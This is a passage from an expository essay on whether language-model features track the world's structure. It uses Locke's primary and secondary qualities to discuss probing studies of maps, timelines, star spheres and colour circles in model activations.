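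These theorems give conditions on the world and the training under which a feature is identifiable. They don't show that a given network meets those conditions. Diameter and redness are probably not independent in real apples, since both change as the fruit ripens, and most language models don't learn the way a JEPA does. Klindt and colleagues describe identifiability as always a joint statement about the world and the learner.

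### Four tests for a feature

Locke's criteria suggest tests that do not depend on any theorem. His claim that ideas of primary qualities resemble their causes suggests a test of structural match. A researcher chooses a relation among objects, such as difference in diameter, and checks whether distances between internal states track it on held-out inputs. Matching instrument readings and matching human judgements are different kinds of evidence. If two surfaces reflect different light but look identical to people, a feature that treats them as identical matches human perception rather than the physical difference.

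Locke's examples of the porphyry and the two hands suggest a test in which the object stays fixed and the channel changes. One could photograph the same apple with three cameras, at two distances and under several lamps. A size feature that tracks the apple should keep the same value throughout, while a feature for the yellow cast of one shed's camera should change. But even an excellent redness feature will fail this test with a black-and-white camera, because no feature can preserve information that the channel discards. A feature that never changes would pass, even though it tracks nothing.

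That is why researchers also need a test that keeps the channel fixed and changes the object, as Locke does when he pounds an almond. With the same camera and lamp, the size feature should change when a larger apple replaces a smaller one. In nature, properties tend to change together, so a larger apple may also be riper and redder. Computer-generated images help because the researcher can enlarge an apple without changing anything else.

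Whether the network uses the feature is a separate question, which Locke could ignore because he defined an idea as something the mind is already aware of. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties an internal state may have: it may carry information, that information may be useful for the system's goals, the information may be in a usable format, and the system may use it. For instance, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before that information is easy to extract.

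Their example of prismatic glasses shows why use matters. Someone who first puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for a cup that is on the right. The visual system has as much information about the cup as before, and the flip preserves all the distances between objects. The failed reach therefore reveals a mistake that measuring information or structural match would not.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents a thing if it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. Someone who finds their way with the map uses the information about the streets but not the information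 about the ink, and someone who mops up milk with it uses neither. Yetman does not require success, so a person who always holds the map upside down is still using it, even though they will get lost in a systematic way.

Intervening on the feature should therefore change the network's output in the way the feature's supposed meaning implies, whether or not the answers get better. In the earlier example, where 0.02 units stood for a millimetre, adding 0.2 to the size feature should make the network grade an apple as though it were 10 millimetres wider. If nothing changes, the feature may carry information that the network never uses, or it may be an artefact of the tool.

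| Kind of feature | Relations it matches | Same object, new channel | Same channel, new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-structured | Those that instruments can measure | Stays put | Moves with the named property |
| Observer-relative | Those that a kind of perceiver defines | Stays put if the channel keeps the needed information | Moves when the object would look different to that perceiver |
| Channel artefact | Those among recordings or encodings | Moves | Stays put |

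The table leaves out causal use because a network may use all three kinds. Some researchers add agreement between separately trained models as a further test.

### The two hands with numbers

Locke's water example shows how a feature can do well on most of these tests and still not give the property we want. Suppose one hand is at 10 degrees and the other at 40, and both go into water at 25. In a simplified model of the nerves, each hand sends a signal equal to the water's temperature minus its own. The cold hand signals +15 and the warm hand −15.

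The two signals do not give the temperature of the water, either separately or together. Hands at 20 and 50 degrees in water at 35 would send the same two signals. Together, the signals do show that the hands differ by 30 degrees.

Now suppose that the system also represents the temperature of each hand. It can then add each signal to the temperature of the hand that sent it:

10 + 15 = 25 and 40 − 15 = 25.

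Both hands now yield the same temperature, which is a useful check. If the system wrongly represented the warm hand as being at 37 degrees, it would get 22 degrees from that hand and 25 from the other, and the mismatch would reveal an error.

For a single hand, the signal matches the structure of the world perfectly. If the cold hand stays at 10 degrees and the water goes from 25 to 30 to 35, the signal goes from +15 to +20 to +25, so every gap is correct. The signal also passes the test of changing the object while the channel stays fixed. It fails only when a different hand is put in the same water. Yet the signal is all that the system receives from the water, and adding it to the hand's temperature gives the water's temperature for any hand. A researcher who checked the network's features one by one might conclude that nothing in it tracked the water's temperature, when two of them together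 did.

A probe could recover the sum even if the network never computes it, because the probe can do the addition itself. To test whether the network adds the two values, the researcher could leave the cold hand's signal at +15 and change the network's internal value for that hand's temperature from 10 to 15. If the network adds them and relies on that hand, its output for the water's temperature should be 30 degrees.

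## Places, dates and the night sky in language models

A language model learns about the world only through text, but position and time are still the best candidates for features that track the world's structure. The distance from Paris to Rome is the same for everyone who measures it, and so is the number of years between two people's deaths. Researchers can compare both with distances between representations inside the network.

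### A map from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They compiled six lists. Three contained the names of places, with 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contained historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD; songs, films and books released since 1950; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each entry through the model, saved the activity at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict a latitude and longitude or a date from that activity.

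They scored the probes by *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On names the probes had not seen in training, the largest Llama-2 model reached 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for years of death. It reached only 0.36 for New York City, which they had expected because most of the places on that list are obscure. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports similar information in the embeddings that language models output, without access to the models' inner layers.

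Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the wording around each name while keeping the place the same. Asking for the coordinates before giving the name made little difference. Writing the name in capitals lowered the scores, and putting ten random tokens before it lowered them further. Probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on that type. The readings therefore depend mostly on the place but partly on the phrasing.

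Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a good score does not show that the model uses the information. They also worry that the geography might be in the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has a separate on/off feature for each country and no idea how the countries are arranged. A probe could multiply "in France" by 46 and "in Italy" by 42, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. It would then give every town the latitude of the middle of its country. The map would look impressive, but the probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates in its own training data.

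To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. For the largest model, leaving the country out of training raised this share from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the geometry and that the probe memorises only the conversion into degrees of latitude and longitude. They concede that on/off features for larger regions could produce the same result.

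### Moving a city inside the model

Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes. They gave the smallest Llama-2 model sentences about famous songs, films and books that broke off partway through the year of release, after "19". Holding one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that the model predicted. Setting a "space neuron" to zero worsened the model's predictions most where the next word was "Europe". Another space neuron mattered most for the codes of climate zones. The neurons clearly affect the output, but a model needs much less than a map to name a continent or a climate zone.

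In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read cities' coordinates from the activity of two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then gave GPT-Neo prompts that named a city and stopped just before its country. At the twelfth layer, they changed the model's activity for the city in small steps, either towards values that the probe would read as the true coordinates or away from them. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats this as a test of whether structural correspondence affects the model's output, since the steps make the match between its internal states and the Earth closer or looser.

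Moving the states away from the truth cut the model's accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, while moving them closer raised it by about 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do.

The lopsided result could also have occurred because pushing a network's activity far enough from its usual values will break almost anything. A related experiment by Chen and colleagues partly addresses this. They trained a separate classifier to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and random changes to the activity did not affect its accuracy. When they shifted the activity for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, although not by enough to change its answer. This is better evidence than the drop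 in accuracy because the change had a predicted direction. But it doesn't rule out a model with only regional labels, since a push towards Buenos Aires might strengthen a label for South America. Asking which of two Argentine cities is farther south would be a better test.

Other experiments examine how models represent space in described scenes. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2 short descriptions such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. After reducing the model's activity to a few dimensions, they found that "left" and "right" pointed in opposite directions, and that the direction for "above and left" was close to the sum of those for "above" and "left". They then steered the model's answers by adding such directions to its activity, and concluded that the model uses them. *From Human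 Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also changed a model's answers to spatial puzzles by replacing its internal states. However, the features faded as processing continued, and those for different kinds of puzzle overlapped little, whereas an animal's brain uses much the same map for many tasks.

### How word counts produce a ring of months

A model trained only on text could learn a map because the distance between places affects which words appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) works out the mathematics for simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The paper's clearest example is the twelve months.

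Let *P*ᵢ be the probability of word *i* and *P*ᵢⱼ the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / [½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)]

measures the departure from that. It is 0 for unrelated words, positive for words that attract each other and negative for words that avoid each other, and it always lies between −2 and 2. Two words that appear together three times as often as chance would predict have *M*ᵢⱼ = 1.

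Earlier work had shown that common embedding methods learn the strongest patterns in the table of these values. These patterns are the table's eigenvectors, which are special ways of assigning a number to each word. If we replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the words' numbers, using that word's row of the table as the weights, every number is multiplied by the same constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embedding, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so patterns with large eigenvalues dominate.

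Karkada and colleagues then assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February should co-occur about as much as August and September. If *C*(*d*) is the value for months *d* apart, the 12-by-12 table of co-occurrences depends on only seven numbers, *C*(0) to *C*(6). Physicists call this translation symmetry because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the table unchanged.

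Now number the months from 0 to 11 and give month *m* the value cos(2π*m*/12), a wave that rises and falls once a year. The weighted sum for month *m* is

Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π(*m* + *d*)/12),

where *d* runs once round the year. Expanding the cosine gives one part with cos(2π*m*/12) and another with sin(2π*m*/12). The sine part cancels because *C* is the same for *d* months ahead as for *d* months back. That leaves

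*λ*₁ cos(2π*m*/12), with *λ*₁ = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*d*/12).

The wave is therefore an eigenvector. A sine wave works equally well and has the same eigenvalue, so the two come as a pair and give month *m* the coordinates

√(*λ*₁/6) · (cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12)).

These are the points of a clock face. Each month lies 30 degrees from the next, and December is next to January.

Waves that repeat two or three times a year are also eigenvectors, and they add further circles. Suppose *C* starts at 1 and halves with each extra month. Then *λ*₁ is about 1.98 and the eigenvalue for the twice-yearly wave is about 0.98, so the yearly circle's radius is about 1.4 times that of the twice-yearly circle. A plot of the two strongest dimensions shows a plain ring, and adding a third dimension makes the ring ripple.

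In the same example, an embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the table exactly matches the order of the distances between months but not their spacing. The squared distance between two months is 2(*C*(0) − *C*(*d*)), so months farther apart in the year are farther apart in the embedding as long as *C* falls steadily. But with the halving values, months one apart are at distance 1, while months six apart are at distance 1.4 instead of the 6 that proportional spacing would give.

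Years do not repeat, so they form an open curve instead of a ring, but the curve's coordinates are still waves. A linear probe can add a few of these waves to approximate a straight line, and each extra wave makes the estimated date more precise. This explains why Gurnee and Tegmark could read dates from Llama-2 with a linear probe, and a similar argument in two dimensions applies to latitude and longitude. Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns that would arise for the 48 contiguous American states if the co-occurrence of two states depended only on the distance between their centres. They found similar patterns in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

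Their proofs cover only simple word embeddings. There is evidence that the predicted shapes also appear in large language models, which, unlike these embeddings, take word order and context into account. Other researchers have found similar shapes for hue, which forms a ring, and for the number of characters in a line of text.

### Deleting the pairs of months

It would be easy to suppose that the ring comes from passages that list the months in order, or from date ranges such as "March to April". To test this, Karkada and colleagues took a table for the 25,000 commonest words in English Wikipedia and set the entry for every pair of months to zero. This has the effect of removing every sentence in which two months appear together. They then computed embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and the embeddings nearly reproduced the values that the researchers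 had erased. (They left May out of the calculation of the ring because "may" is also a verb.)

Their explanation is that the time of year affects a great many words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. Suppose each seasonal word *i* has a favourite time of year *t*ᵢ, and its probability at time *t* is

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*ᵢ[1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)],

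where *g* is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ[1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)],

where *K* depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. The symmetry that the earlier derivation assumed now follows from a hidden variable, the season, and it applies to every seasonal word.

This makes the ring very hard to remove. The pairs of months fill 144 of the table's 625 million entries, while the seasonal patterns come from all the words whose use varies with the time of year. The more such words there are, the less the missing entries matter. The embedding also has to compress the table. With as many dimensions as words, it would in theory copy the zeros in the missing entries and lose the ring, but with 1,000 it has room only for patterns that many words share. In a further test, ten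 strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The deletion experiment rules out the most superficial explanation of the ring and suggests that the months fall in order because the seasons affect so much of what people write about. These are mostly the seasons of the northern hemisphere. December is a summer month in Chile, so embeddings trained only on Chilean writing would presumably show the same ring with "ski" on the opposite side.

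### The Earth or the text

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, argues that success with probes cannot settle whether a language model maps the Earth or only the text that people write about it. He repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's study with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers whatever its context. He represented a name such as "New York" mostly by averaging the embeddings of its words. Although no network processed the names, probes on these averages scored between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death.

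The smallest Llama-2 model did much better, scoring 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. But Barenholtz shows that most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35. Within centuries, no model or embedding ordered people's deaths with a correlation above 0.12.

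He also looked for words whose embeddings are closer to the names of places in one part of the world than another. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" are closer to the names of places farther east, "ucla" to those farther west, and "dengue" to those in the south. Together, such words give a place's rough position without explicit coordinates. This raises a worry similar to the one about on/off features for countries, except that here the clues are thousands of small differences in vocabulary. Borders depend on people's agreement in a way that distances do not, so we should classify a feature that mainly carries a place's country as matching a human arrangement more than a physical one.

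Some of Barenholtz's own results support the other side. He improved the static embeddings by giving each Wikipedia article its own vector, so that places with the same name no longer shared one. These embeddings scored 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, but their typical error was still about 2,450 kilometres, compared with 760 for Llama-2. He then removed from Llama-2's activations everything a linear probe could use to identify a place's country. A new probe on the remainder could no longer locate places on the globe, but it ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. So Llama-2 encodes some geographic information beyond which country a place is in.

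Barenholtz's most striking result is that when he left a whole continent out of the probe's training, the predictions for that continent were worse than guessing its average position, whichever representation he used. He takes this as a sign that the probes generalise only within familiar groups. However, the derivation from word counts predicts curved maps, and a linear probe fitted to one part of a curve can be very inaccurate on another. A good map could therefore fail this test if it encoded coordinates as waves. The failure shows only that no simple linear readout of latitude works everywhere. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

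The two sides disagree partly about what word statistics are. Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted "superficial statistics" with representations that reflect the real world, and Barenholtz uses static embeddings as an example of the statistics. If Karkada and colleagues are right, the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Nearby places trade, fight wars and share weather, so people mention them together. The statistics would then reflect the Earth's geometry, and a static embedding that recovers a blurred map from them would also have learned something about the Earth.

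Locke would not have objected that a language model learns about places indirectly, through text, since on his account shape too reaches the mind through a chain of causes. A feature tracks the Earth if the relations inside the model follow distances on the Earth, rather than habits of writing, where the two differ. If Wikipedia doubled its coverage of one region, such a feature should stay the same, because the region would not have moved.

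### Where text and world disagree

Wars are one such case. Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the curve of years in their Wikipedia embeddings at both world wars. People write far more about 1914 to 1918, for example, than about the years on either side. This heavy coverage slightly breaks the rule that co-occurrence depends only on the gap between two years, so at these points the embedding reflects the text rather than the even spacing of years.

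Other distortions come from the tokeniser. Gemma 2 2B reads years one digit at a time, so its internal states for 1735, 1835 and 1935, which end in the same digits, are unusually similar. For the American states, its strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left that pattern out of their comparison with geography. Both distortions are channel artefacts, in the terms used for the apple network, and they occur in the same activity as a fairly good timeline and map. But a larger network can also correct for its channel. The double meaning of "may" distorts the month's static embedding, but Gemma uses the context to put May back in its place on the ring.

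People's mistakes about maps can also get into text. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew it to the northeast, since Nevada is mostly east of California, but Reno is to the northwest. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, put this question and 13 others to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, ten times each. In half the questions, the positions of the states, countries or continents suggest the wrong answer. GPT-4 answered 33 percent of these correctly and 86 percent of the rest.

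Toronto, for instance, is slightly south of Portland, Oregon, although Canada is mostly north of the United States. On this question and a similar one, the three models together gave 4 correct answers out of 60. Philadelphia is south of Rome, and the models got that pair wrong every time. The models were from 2022 and 2023. The test was small, and it was also harsh, since Toronto is only 4 degrees off due east from Portland and the models nearly always got the "east" right.

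The errors have at least two possible causes. The model's internal map might put Toronto north of Portland, as we would expect if it places cities mainly by country, as Barenholtz found. Or the map might be accurate, but the model might answer from the countries' positions. GPT-4 could print the correct coordinates of both cities and still give the wrong direction, so it had the information in some form. Fulman and colleagues attribute the mistakes to associations learned from text that contains people's misconceptions and simplifications, but they tested only the answers. Someone would have to probe the two cities' positions in the same model to find out whether the feature was wrong or the model didn't use it.

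### The sky as seen from the ground

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky. They chose 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars with proper names, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what is nearby, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and ran all 4,700 sentences through seven open models with between 32 and 235 billion parameters. None of the sentences mentioned coordinates.

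At each layer they kept only the directions along which the activity varied most, usually eight, and fitted a linear map from these to points on a sphere. They predicted each object's position from a fit that had left that object out. In six of the models, the best layers reached *R*² scores of 65 to 85 percent, with typical errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A constellation is usually 10 to 15 degrees from centre to edge, so the predictions tend to fall in the right constellation or a neighbouring one. The fit was poor only for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

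Astronomers locate stars by right ascension and declination, the sky's versions of longitude and latitude. Right ascension jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so a flat chart puts some neighbouring stars at opposite edges. Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the distances between a language model's internal states with those that a sphere and a flat chart would each produce, and found no trace of the jump that a flat chart would have caused.

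The sphere also omits how far away the stars are. Their distances vary by a factor of about a thousand, so the researchers checked whether nearer stars lay closer to the centre of the fitted sphere, even on a distorted scale. The correlations were weak and differed in sign between models, and only Llama's reached statistical significance, by a narrow margin. An object's type had the clearest influence on its distance from the centre, with constellations farther out than stars. Objects that people write about more often also lay slightly closer to the centre.

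The sphere in these models accurately represents the stars' directions from Earth, but not their arrangement in space. Sirius and Adhara appear close together in the constellation Canis Major, but Sirius is less than 9 light-years away and Adhara is about 400. From a planet near Adhara, Sirius would be in a quite different part of the sky.

This feature is observer-relative because it depends on a point of view, but it differs from Locke's secondary qualities. The violet's blue depends on the kind of eyes that look at it, while the angle between Sirius and Adhara depends only on where the observer is, and would be the same for a camera, a person and a bee in the same place. Combining a star's direction with its distance would give its position in space, much as adding the hand's temperature to its signal gave the temperature of the water. Anyone who knows both the directions and the distances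 can work out how the sky looks from anywhere else. The models' training text surely included stellar distances, but this part of their activity does not include them.

It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. When the prompts asked about an object's age, temperature or mythology instead of its neighbours, the pattern almost disappeared from the strongest directions. Models that could reason before answering gave most stars' coordinates to within 1 degree, far more precisely than the sphere would allow. These models include gpt-oss, which hardly has the sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the sphere, so nobody yet knows whether changing it would change an answer.

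### Overtones on a sphere

In October 2026, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane) argued that the explanation from word counts also covers the sky. The paper extended the theory from shifts along a line or round a ring to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. If how often two stars' names appear together depends only on the angle between the stars, the embedding should consist of spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sine and cosine waves are to a ring.

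Write a star's direction as a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) at distance 1 from the centre. The three harmonics of degree 1 are just *x*, *y* and *z*, up to a constant, so together they form an ordinary sphere. The five of degree 2 are more wrinkled:

*xy*, *yz*, *zx*, *x*² − *y*² and 3*z*² − 1.

The five spherical harmonics of degree 2 take equal values at opposite points of the sky. There are seven of degree 3, and so on. As with the months, the higher degrees change the distances between internal states but keep the order of those distances, as long as co-occurrence falls steadily with the angle between points in the sky.

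Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activity that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the four strongest patterns were mainly of degree 1 and the next four mainly of degree 2, followed by degree 3. Degree 1 took up four patterns instead of three because one of them mostly separated stars from constellations. They found the same sequence in five of the seven models. They conclude that the representation is a set of spherical harmonics rather than a sphere. This adds to the earlier description more than it corrects it, since the degree 1 part, which is the strongest, is still a sphere.

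They also looked for the pattern in text. From 24 old astronomy books, they kept the four star guides, totaling 131,000 tokens, in which names appeared together more often when the objects were closer in the sky. Embeddings computed from these guides put objects in roughly the right directions. Their average agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects' positions. Mistral Large 2 scored 0.92. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap, and a large language model could easily have been trained on that much.

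Storan and colleagues chose books whose word counts already follow the sky, which weakens this evidence because embeddings of those books are then more likely to follow it too. They point out, though, that a simple correlation does not guarantee the full pattern. The degree-2 part in the books was only slightly better than chance. Their theorems, like those of Karkada and colleagues, apply to word embeddings, so extending them to the activity of a large model relies on the observed resemblance.

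The same theory accounts for chords in Bach's chorales. Shifting all the chords in pitch hardly changes how often they occur together, and their embeddings form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how musical keys relate. That circle comes from the way Bach composed rather than from any landscape or sky. A tidy geometric shape inside a model therefore shows that people use some words or symbols in a regular way, but the regularity may come from nature or from convention.

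Whether co-occurrence of names in text is linked to position in the sky depends on the kind of writing. A sample of general Wikipedia text 130 times as long as the star guides showed no link, because most uses of the names there had nothing to do with stargazing. The guides show the link because they describe the sky region by region for readers looking up from the Earth. If astronomers had instead written mainly about which stars are near each other in space, the same learning process should have produced a map that included distances.

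## Colour in models that learn from text and from images

Colour, unlike the layout of the night sky, depends on the observer's eyes. Language models that learn only from text cannot see, so they are a good test of how much a system can learn about colour without sight.

### Why hues form a circle

On a colour wheel, red leads through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Visible wavelengths run in a line from about 400 nanometres, which looks violet, to about 700, which looks red, so light itself does not have this circular order. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the line, yet violet looks more like red than green does. The purples between them on the wheel have no wavelength of their own. People see purple when long and short wavelengths reach the eye together.

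The circle comes from the eye and the nerves behind it. The retina has three types of cone cell, which respond most strongly to long, medium and short wavelengths. Each type adds up the light it receives into one signal:

*q*ᵢ = Σ *E*(λ) *R*(λ) *s*ᵢ(λ).

The sum runs over the wavelengths λ. *E* is the light from the lamp, *R* is the surface's reflectance (the share of light it sends back at each wavelength), and *s*ᵢ is the sensitivity of cone type *i*. Different mixes of wavelengths can give the same total, so two surfaces with quite different reflectances can produce the same three signals and look identical under that lamp. Colour scientists call such pairs metamers.

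Nerve cells then compare the signals, which is known as opponent processing. In a simplified version, they compute two differences from the long, medium and short signals *L*, *M* and *S*:

*L* − *M* and *S* − (*L* + *M*)/2.

If we plot these two numbers as a point in a plane, grey is at the centre. The distance from the centre gives the vividness of the colour and the direction gives its hue, so the hues form a circle.

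Suppose a red light produces the signals *L* = 8, *M* = 2 and *S* = 0, and a blue light produces 1, 1 and 8. Their points are (6, −5) and (0, 7). Shone together, the lights give (6, 2), which lies in a direction between the two, and people see purple. No single wavelength gives that direction, because wavelengths that strongly excite the long-wave cones barely affect the short-wave ones. (Real opponent signals don't line up exactly with the hues that look pure to people, so this is only a sketch.)

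The shape that hues form depends on the number of cone types in the eye. John Dalton, who described his own colour-blindness, had only two. Apart from brightness, the signals from two cone types can vary only in the difference between them, so his hues would have lain on a line from blue through grey to yellow. Many birds have four cone types, which leave three differences. Their hues would correspond to directions in three-dimensional space, which form a sphere.

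### Four views of what colour is

Philosophers disagree about whether colours depend on perceivers. Those who hold present-day versions of Locke's view, which treats colours as powers or dispositions, say a thing is red if it would look red to normal people in normal light. This view explains why tomatoes stay red in the dark and still makes redness depend on how things look, but its defenders have to say who counts as normal.

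Alex Byrne and David Hilbert argued in 2003 that colours are physical properties, namely types of reflectance. Their best evidence is that a tomato looks about as red at noon as under a kitchen bulb, although very different light reaches the eye. Its reflectance stays the same, so vision seems to track reflectance. But surfaces with different reflectances can look the same colour under a given light (such surfaces are called metamers). Byrne and Hilbert therefore have to identify red with a large class of reflectances, and they accept that this class would be of no interest to anyone without human vision.

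Jonathan Cohen holds that colours are relations between objects, perceivers and circumstances. The same paint sample can look pure green to one person and slightly bluish to another, though both pass every test for normal vision. Cohen sees no principled way to decide which is right, and concludes in *The Red and the Real* (2009) that the sample is pure green for one and bluish green for the other.

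Paul Boghossian and David Velleman defended a projection theory of colour in 1989. When a tomato looks red, the redness seems spread over its skin, and seems to be neither a power to affect people nor a pattern of reflectance. They argue that experience attributes to the tomato a quality that belongs to the visual field, and that the tomato is therefore not red.

We can classify network features without settling this dispute, because on all four views the hue circle gets its structure from human vision. Even Byrne and Hilbert need human cones to explain which reflectances belong together.

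### Colour words without sight

Locke would probably have expected a language model to know nothing about the colour circle. In Book III of the *Essay* he tells of a studious blind man who announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concluded that words cannot give anyone a simple idea that their senses have not supplied. That may be true of the idea of scarlet, but relations among colours are easier to put into words. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar.

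Abdou and colleagues looked for the same understanding in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained on text. They compared the models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. In an earlier survey, 51 people each gave one-word names to 330 colour samples. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common names and assigned each the average CIELAB position of the samples given that name. They then put the names into plain sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged each model's activity over the sentences.

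They first tested whether pairs of colours that are more alike in CIELAB are also more alike in the model. They scored this with Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means that, ignoring ties, it agreed with CIELAB on about 62 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. This match is real but weak, and fastText, a set of static word embeddings, scored almost as high at 0.23. Within the BERT family, the best scores rose from 0.08 for the smallest model to 0.24 for the largest.

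The second test gave much higher scores. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the CIELAB position of each of the 330 samples from the embeddings of its names. For BERT, the map explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation than one trained on shuffled colours.

But this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The input for each sample was an average of its names' embeddings, weighted by how many people chose each name. If 30 people call a sample green and 21 call it blue, the average already places it near the border between the two. A linear map could learn one position for each of the 18 names and average them, even if the embeddings were 18 arbitrary lists of numbers. Shuffling the colours does not rule this out. The probes for latitude raised a similar worry.

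The ring itself is clearer in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), who gave colour names to an OpenAI text-embedding model and reduced its 3,072 dimensions to three. The names formed a rough loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. A model that had arranged colours by wavelength would have left red and violet at opposite ends. But the distances around the loop only weakly matched those on an ideal colour wheel. The researchers had also removed dull colours from the list, which would tend to empty the middle of the loop but would not put the remaining names in order.

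Karkada and colleagues list both the colour wheel and the months as continua that wrap around. Their derivation from word counts would therefore predict that hues also form a ring, if hues co-occur as regularly as months do.

Some experiments that seem to test colour words give the model more information than the words alone would. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) compared four open models with people's judgements of how similar colours look. They found a circle of hues that was clearest in the early-middle layers and faded in later ones. But their prompts named colours by the codes that web designers use. The code #9B081A stands for 155 units of red, 8 of green and 26 of blue, so a model could work out the hue by arithmetic. The result shows that the models convert these codes into representations whose similarities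 resemble those people judge, but it doesn't show that they learned the circle from ordinary talk about colours.

Other researchers ask models to judge colours. Singh and Chopra note that Raja Marjieh and colleagues recovered the colour wheel from such judgements in 2023. A model's answers can also reflect built-in preferences. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested models on a board game in which players guess a shade from a short verbal clue. When the clue was a nonsense word, many models tended to choose blue, and the paper attributes many of their errors on real words to the same kind of preference.

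### What text leaves out about the senses

Colour may be one of the easier sensory subjects to learn from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

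For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 cases on the first group of scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six successes on the sensory and movement scales were GPT-4's, and none came from the two text-only models.

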